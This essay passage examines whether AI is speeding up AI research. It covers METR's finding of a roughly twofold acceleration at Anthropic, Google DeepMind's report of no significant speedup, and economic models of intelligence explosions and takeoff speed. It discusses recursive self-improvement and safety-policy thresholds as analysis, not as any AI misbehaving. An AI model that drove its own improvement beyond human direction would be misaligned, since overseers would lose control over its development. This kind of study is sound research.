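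The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After considering everything they had seen, most of METR's team also estimated a speedup of about a factor of two, but they said they would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

Unreleased models affect the estimate, and Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. thezvi notes that an earlier estimate, in the document accompanying a Haiku model, was about 1.7, and that someone looking only at the public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend.

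#### Ruling out training compute

Companies usually get better models by using more computing power for training, so the obvious explanation for faster progress is that Anthropic had started to increase its training compute faster. If compute had kept growing at a constant rate, its contribution would already be part of the old trend and couldn't explain a change in it.

METR had Anthropic's compute figures for each kind of training and was confident that no such change had caused the acceleration. Readers can't check this, because the figures are not in the public version.

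The finding covers only training compute. More chips for experiments, more staff or a good idea could also have sped up progress without AI's help.

#### How much of it was due to AI

METR attributes most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though with significant uncertainty. It thinks other causes probably played a large role in the acceleration in late 2025.

An increase in an index is weak evidence of what caused it. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its own index also began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, the same factor of 1.9. Claude was writing almost none of Anthropic's code at that time. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. Evidently, a new training method can double the pace by itself, at least for a while.

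METR's case for AI as the cause therefore depends on the other evidence, such as the interviews, the surveys and whatever Anthropic removed. The published evidence is at least consistent. If AI was responsible for just over half of the extra 0.9, it raised the pace of progress by about 45%. By Greenblatt's formula, this would take a serial acceleration of about 2.6, and attributing the entire increase to AI would take 4.7. Some staff say they are 12 times as productive, but a true twelvefold acceleration should have made progress nearly three times as fast. So the self-reports are probably too high, or much of what they measure doesn't lead to better models, but the index is still compatible with a large effect.

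Staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people, and much less from AI working alone. McCandlish said that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. METR saw some signs that this would change soon. It saw no evidence that a shortage of compute, data or new algorithms would hold back progress over the following 12 months. But it was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

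#### Why the estimate could be wrong

METR gives reasons for doubt in both directions, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German translation.

The estimate could be too high because the index mostly contains tasks with checkable answers, and progress on vaguer tasks may not have doubled. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, also mention that Anthropic's earlier progress may look slower than it was. METR has reasons to think that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually low. The 1.9 is the ratio of recent progress to a baseline rate, so if Anthropic's normal rate was a third higher than the baseline METR used, the same recent progress would be only 1.4 times normal.

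METR's estimate could be too low because some growth rates had increased again shortly before METR finished, and an average over the whole year hides this. The index has also sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects. And because AI was continually taking over more research tasks, the estimate for October may already have been out of date when METR published it on November 5.

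Few people seem to have expected a result this large. METR's team had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because ideas get harder to find and so much depends on compute. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who was not speaking for the project, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold its safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

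### Google DeepMind's report

Three weeks before METR published its findings, Google DeepMind reached nearly the opposite conclusion about its own research. The safety report for the company's new model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though it also found that some parts of research are becoming automated while humans remain involved. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* lists this assessment among those that Google DeepMind had not made for earlier models.

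*Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), another Russian news report, states that AI wrote more than 75% of Google's production code. The share of code changes that staff handed over completely to an agent rose from 7.5% to 11.9% between April and September 2026. People checked every change before release and were still essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out what had gone wrong in a training run. Argon solved only about half of the problems on an internal test.

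Google DeepMind surveyed 12 senior leaders and specialists and tracked its models on an index built from 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 1, 2026, and by 0.118 a month afterward. The later rate was 1.3 times as fast, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and more compute.

Google's leaders have described the company's progress in quite different ways. The week the report came out, co-founder Sergey Brin said that Google was starting on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. Later in October, chief executive Sundar Pichai said on a podcast that Google was "pretty far from the end state", according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. Pichai also called the 75% figure almost meaningless, because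 AI now influences every piece of code the company touches.

At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August, told the Financial Times that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in its models' abilities. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) and *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (Mint, 2026) both report the interview, but neither mentions any measurement behind the remark. Google released three more models after Argon, so the effect may have grown since the October report. But "self-improvement" could also mean only that researchers use Gemini to build Gemini, which the October report did not rule out.

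### Why the two companies' results differ

The disagreement is smaller than the headlines suggest. According to the Russian report on OpenAI, the company's internal version of Epoch AI's index showed progress of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024.

| Company | When the faster period starts | Speed compared with earlier trend |
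|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (METR) | October 2025 | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | 1.3 times, not statistically significant |
| OpenAI | August 2025 | 1.2 times Epoch AI's estimate |

All three figures point upward. Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration, but its later period was only about six months long, and with so little data a real acceleration can fail to reach statistical significance. Google DeepMind's figure of 1.3 is the low end of the range that METR's team said would not surprise them at Anthropic.

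Each company also chose its own tests for its index, and the spacing of scores on such an index is partly arbitrary, so 1.3 on one and 1.9 on another could describe the same improvement. Google DeepMind's tests may include more kinds of work on which AI has been slow to improve.

The 88% figure is less informative about speed than it seems, because a change counts as needing a person whether that person rewrote all of it or corrected a single line. If agents did nine tenths of the work on every change, every change would still need a person, but people would get through ten times as many. METR found that Anthropic's acceleration also came mostly from people working with AI. The two companies therefore disagree about how much faster research goes, though they agree about how it gets done.

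Part of the difference may be real. METR studied a company whose staff were using its strongest unreleased models, while thezvi, who tests many models, saw no reason to prefer Argon to the best ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. A weaker assistant should speed up research less. Google DeepMind also says that extra compute and investment put Argon above its trend, whereas METR ruled out faster growth in training compute at Anthropic. AI's contribution is harder to isolate when a company is rapidly adding chips.

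Google DeepMind assessed itself, and the finding supported its conclusion that the risk from AI speeding up AI research was still low. METR, an outside group, examined Anthropic. METR takes no payment for such work, though it accepts free access to models from the companies it evaluates. But it had to rely on an index and records supplied by Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public and so had a commercial reason to look fast as well as a reason to look safe. If METR could score both companies' internal models on the same tests over the same months, we would know how much of the gap between 1.3 and 1.9 comes from differences between the companies and how much from differences in measurement.

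## Does human-level AI imply fast AI progress?

METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed while people still did much of the research. Many forecasters expect a far bigger speedup once AI can do all of it. Their reasoning goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), in which the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

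The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 6*, an online summary of one chapter, gives his basic equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once a system works on its own improvement, it supplies more effort as it gets smarter, so progress speeds up unless recalcitrance also rises. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) describes a model by Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

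Good's machine starts out far better than people. An argument that starts from an AI that merely matches them needs more steps:

1. A human-level AI can do AI research.
2. Companies can copy it cheaply.
3. More research labour makes progress faster.
4. Each improvement makes the next one at least as easy.
5. Nothing else holds research back.

### From one AI researcher to millions

The first premise is true if "human-level" means the level of AI researchers rather than that of the median adult. But most milestones that people call "human-level" don't meet that standard.

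Copying a human-level AI would cost almost nothing, but each copy needs chips to run on. If one AI researcher cost $20 million a year to run, a company would do better to hire a person. Cunningham and colleagues therefore call research automatable only when AI can match human researchers at equal cost. The usual reply is that running costs are probably far below this level. One estimate is that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Even if that is a hundred times too high, OpenAI could still run the equivalent of 200,000, many times its staff.

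It is less clear how much all these researchers would add. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No matter how many of today's engineers join the team, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Copies of one model also tend to share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

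Better ways of dividing up and coordinating work can raise this limit. If coordination improves as fast as the AI workforce grows, the limit makes no difference. If it improves somewhat more slowly, an explosion can still happen, but later. If it improves more slowly still, automation speeds up progress but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody knows which of these is true. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping.

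### Ideas get harder to find

Research usually gets harder as a field advances. Thorstad compares it to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

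The best-known example comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, in line with Moore's law, but the productivity of the research behind this growth fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that AIs doing research will face the same problem, because it comes from the subject and not from whoever studies it.

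This is a good reason to reject the premise that each improvement makes the next at least as easy. But an intelligence explosion can happen even while ideas get harder to find, as long as each improvement adds enough research effort to make up for the extra difficulty.

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, or about 21 times. Research effort had to grow 18-fold to sustain that pace, which is about four doublings, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings in transistor count. If better chips had done the research, with no need for new factories, effort would have grown much faster than this required, and progress would have accelerated. Drug research has no such feedback loop, since a new drug doesn't help anyone discover the next one.

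### A model of the feedback loop

Economists describe the balance between growing effort and growing difficulty with a simple model, which Whitfill and Wu apply to AI:

Rate of improvement of A ∝ A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of AI software. If A doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. F is research effort, and the exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. Doubling the effort doubles the speed of research when λ is 1, but less than doubles it when λ is below 1, because some of the effort duplicates other work. The exponent φ measures how past progress affects further progress. In this model, ideas get harder to find when φ is below 1, meaning that constant effort produces smaller and smaller percentage gains.

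Suppose that AI does all the research, so research effort is proportional to A. The rate of improvement is then proportional to A^(φ + λ). Once A doubles, the next doubling requires twice as large an improvement, but A improves 2^(φ + λ) times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1 − φ − λ) times as long as the one before, and progress accelerates if φ + λ is greater than 1.

For illustration, let φ be 0.2 and λ be 1. Ideas get much harder to find, but each doubling still takes only 0.87 times as long as the last. Now suppose that a fixed supply of compute reduces labour's exponent from 1 to 0.55, the figure Greenblatt guessed. The exponents then add to 0.75, so each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last, and progress slows.

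The table shows how long ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take. In one column, the first doubling takes a year. In the other, research starts out 16 times faster, the speedup Greenblatt's formula gives for the imaginary AutomatedCorp.

| | Each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings, if the first takes a year | Ten doublings, starting 16 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
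| Effort grows with A, labour exponent 1 | 0.87 times as long | 5.8 years | 4 months |
| Effort grows with A, labour exponent 0.55 | 1.19 times as long | 25 years | 18 months |
| Effort stays constant | 1.74 times as long | 344 years | 22 years |

Progress that accelerates from a slow start can take almost six years to achieve what slowing progress achieves in 18 months from a fast start. With the exponent of 0.55 and the fast start, each doubling would take less than a year until software was about 65,000 times as good as it was initially, if that much improvement is possible. Forecasters therefore need to know both how much research speeds up when AI takes it over and whether it keeps accelerating afterward.

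If labour and compute are complements, adding labour raises research effort only up to a ceiling, as in the debate over compute bottlenecks, and the bottom row of the table applies. Progress could then keep accelerating only if φ were above 1. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible because it would mean that even a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion.

### Estimates of the returns to research

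Researchers usually estimate the two exponents together, as r = λ/(1 − φ). During steady growth, r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort. The condition φ + λ > 1 is the same as r > 1. In the example above, r is 1.25 when the labour exponent λ is 1, and 0.69 when λ is 0.55.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, make the best-known recent case that r is high enough. They argue from the record of how quickly research has improved AI algorithms that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli compares their estimate with others:

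| Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Several areas of software (Eth and Davidson) | | 1–4 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Mainly the compute needed to run language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but most of the ranges also include values below 1. The threshold is 1 only if all research effort grows in step with software. If labour's exponent is 0.55, r must be at least 1.8, and only the central estimate for language models is that high.

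The underlying data vary even more. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending on the method and the size of the models. If research staff grow 2.4-fold a year and are the only input, these figures imply an r of about 0.5 to 2.6. If some past improvements depended on ever-larger training runs, past progress overstates what AI researchers could do with a fixed number of chips.

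Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by about 15% for acceleration to sustain itself without more chips or people. They compare this with the 16-point rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8 and the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. If that gain was real, it comes to 9% per point, which is too little for self-sustaining acceleration, and Greenblatt's guess of a 1.55-fold gain would make it less than 3%.

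This doesn't conflict with METR's finding that Anthropic had sped up, because Anthropic could also add chips and people. But the 15% threshold assumes that r is 1. If r is 1.89, as in the estimate for language models, the threshold falls to about 8%, and the reported 9% would exceed it. Cunningham and colleagues also expect each point to be worth more as models improve.

### Doing more tasks and doing them cheaply

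The simple model implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates progress in capability from progress in efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much of that work it gets done with a given amount of compute.

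An explosion requires AI to improve fast enough in both efficiency and capability. If AI gets more efficient but can't take on new tasks, the tasks left to people hold research back. If it takes on new tasks without getting more efficient, the company has to spread the same chips over more work. Tadepalli estimates a return for each kind of improvement, and both returns have to be above 1 for an explosion. The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws.

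Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out compute for experiments and estimates AI capability from METR's time horizons. It assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and no task above it, and that research tasks have the same distribution of lengths as METR's test tasks. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do.

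GPT-5's uneven results on tasks of similar length don't fit this picture well, and METR's tests probably contain a smaller share of long tasks than real research does. Both problems make the capability estimate doubtful, and the second probably makes it too high. The finding about efficiency is more useful. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs together, so measuring that rate better would reduce the uncertainty most.

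### How short each round can get

If each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last and the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) doubts that anyone working on these models believes this would happen, and examines what might prevent it.

Ord emphasizes generation time, the time it takes to get from one improved AI to the next. In 1985, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff imagined AI doing the work that keeps Moore's law going. In his scenario, the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the next takes one year because the AIs now think twice as fast, the one after that takes six months, and so on, so that speed becomes infinite after four years. But this works only if generation time shrinks toward zero. Designing a new chip and building the equipment to make it takes time, however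 fast the designers think. If there is any minimum generation time, speed can't become infinite in a finite time, no matter how large each improvement is.

Growth could still be extremely fast. Suppose each round makes software 20% better, and the time per round falls from six months to two weeks but no further. The growth rate then rises from 1.44-fold a year to about 114-fold a year and stays there. Ord finds a path like this plausible: steady growth at human speed, a period of acceleration, steady growth at machine speed, and finally a plateau as the software approaches some limit.

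Training a new model from scratch takes months, which could keep the time between model generations long. Eth and Davidson discuss this obstacle and the cost of experiments, and think there are possible workarounds. One is that better algorithms also shorten training. If an algorithm halves the compute a model needs, a company can train an equally good model in half the time. But it can't also use the saved compute to train a better model, so shortening each round means giving up some improvement.

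Thorstad doubts that acceleration would last. A 1960 model of world population fitted the past well and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at about 11 billion around 2100. Thorstad thinks the claim that there will be an intelligence explosion needs extraordinary evidence because it is extraordinary, and that its defenders haven't provided that evidence.

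He argues against the claim that AI will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He concedes that diminishing returns may not be a serious obstacle to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. He also makes the point behind Amdahl's law, that if a tenth of a process can't speed up, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. That would rule out infinite growth, but a tenfold speed-up would still fit ten years of AI progress into one.

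### Human level is neither sufficient nor necessary

An AI could match people on every test it has taken and still do poor research. The tests might miss an ability that matters at every step, such as noticing that an exciting result comes from a mistake in the code. *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025) cites the economists' O-ring model, in which the worst performer determines how well a group does. In basketball, for example, the other team can keep shooting over the weakest defender. Cowen expects people to become the worst performers in teams that include AI, which would waste much of the AI's extra intelligence. When AI works alone, its own weakest ability could limit it in the same way. Even an AI without such a weakness might do little to speed up progress if it cost too much to run or if research had to wait for compute.

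AI can also speed up research before it reaches human level. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found ways to cut the time needed to train language models by 1%. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic is much larger.

Tadepalli's model suggests how much AI could speed up research before it can do every task. Suppose AI does 90% of research tasks instantly and at no cost, while all the human researchers move to the remaining 10%. If progress requires every task in fixed proportions, research becomes ten times faster. If abundant work on some tasks can partly make up for scarce work on others, research becomes about 370 times faster with the elasticity of substitution that Tadepalli uses (0.61). Real AI researchers would need chips, so the gain would be smaller, but AI could still transform research even if it were useless at a tenth of the tasks.

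Automating the last tasks would also matter, because people would no longer limit the pace. But AI's effect on research should grow gradually before then, and how large it is at any moment depends on which tasks remain.

Tom Davidson's 2023 model of take-off, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as an early formal model of the subject, starts well before human level. It estimates how long it takes to get from AI that could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their value, to AI that could do all of them. It tracks "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train an AI system with the efficiency of its algorithms.

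Davidson's best guess was that this would take 10,000 times as much effective compute. He expected effective compute to grow at least fivefold a year during this period, and possibly a hundredfold, partly because AI would already be helping with the research. At those rates, the transition would take between two and six years. Allowing for other uncertainties, Davidson put the chance that it would take less than one year at about 25%, less than three years at 50% and less than ten years at 80%. He guessed that superintelligence would follow within another year unless people chose to go slower.

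The factor of 10,000 is the weakest part of the model. Some of the evidence for a small gap comes from comparing chimpanzee and human brains, which treats intelligence as a single scale. Davidson recognized that if AI is much better at some tasks than at others, it could do 20% of the work long before it can do the rest. The uneven abilities of current models make this a serious possibility, though they also make it likely that AI will speed up some kinds of research early.

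### Faster AI and a faster economy

Rapid progress in AI doesn't have to mean rapid economic growth. Cowen is optimistic about the technology but expects it to add only about half a percentage point to annual growth. If growth would otherwise be 2%, the economy would be about 16% larger after 30 years than it would have been without AI's contribution. One reason is that other steps become bottlenecks. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, patients still have to wait for regulators to approve them. Sectors that are slow to adopt AI also make up a growing share of the economy as the others become more productive. Cowen expects AI to spread faster than electricity, which took up to forty years, but he doesn't expect it to transform the economy in a few years.

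Most of these obstacles are weaker inside an AI company, which can give a new model to its own researchers without waiting for regulators or reluctant customers. Davidson's forecasts reflect this difference. He thought AI might go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in about three years, but that businesses would take about ten years to use it for nearly all of them. Progress could also be concentrated in skills that help AI research, such as optimizing code, and be less useful to a hospital or a building firm. Cunningham and colleagues consider an acceleration in these narrow skills more likely in the near term than a broad one. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine tenths of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

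The economy still affects AI progress, because revenue pays for chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the feedback loop through the wider economy together with the one through software. In one simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to infinite growth within six years. The 5% assumption is modest, but no company has fully automated software research. Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loop to be slower than the software loop, so a company whose AI researchers ran short of compute might have to wait for revenue from other sectors to grow before it could buy more.
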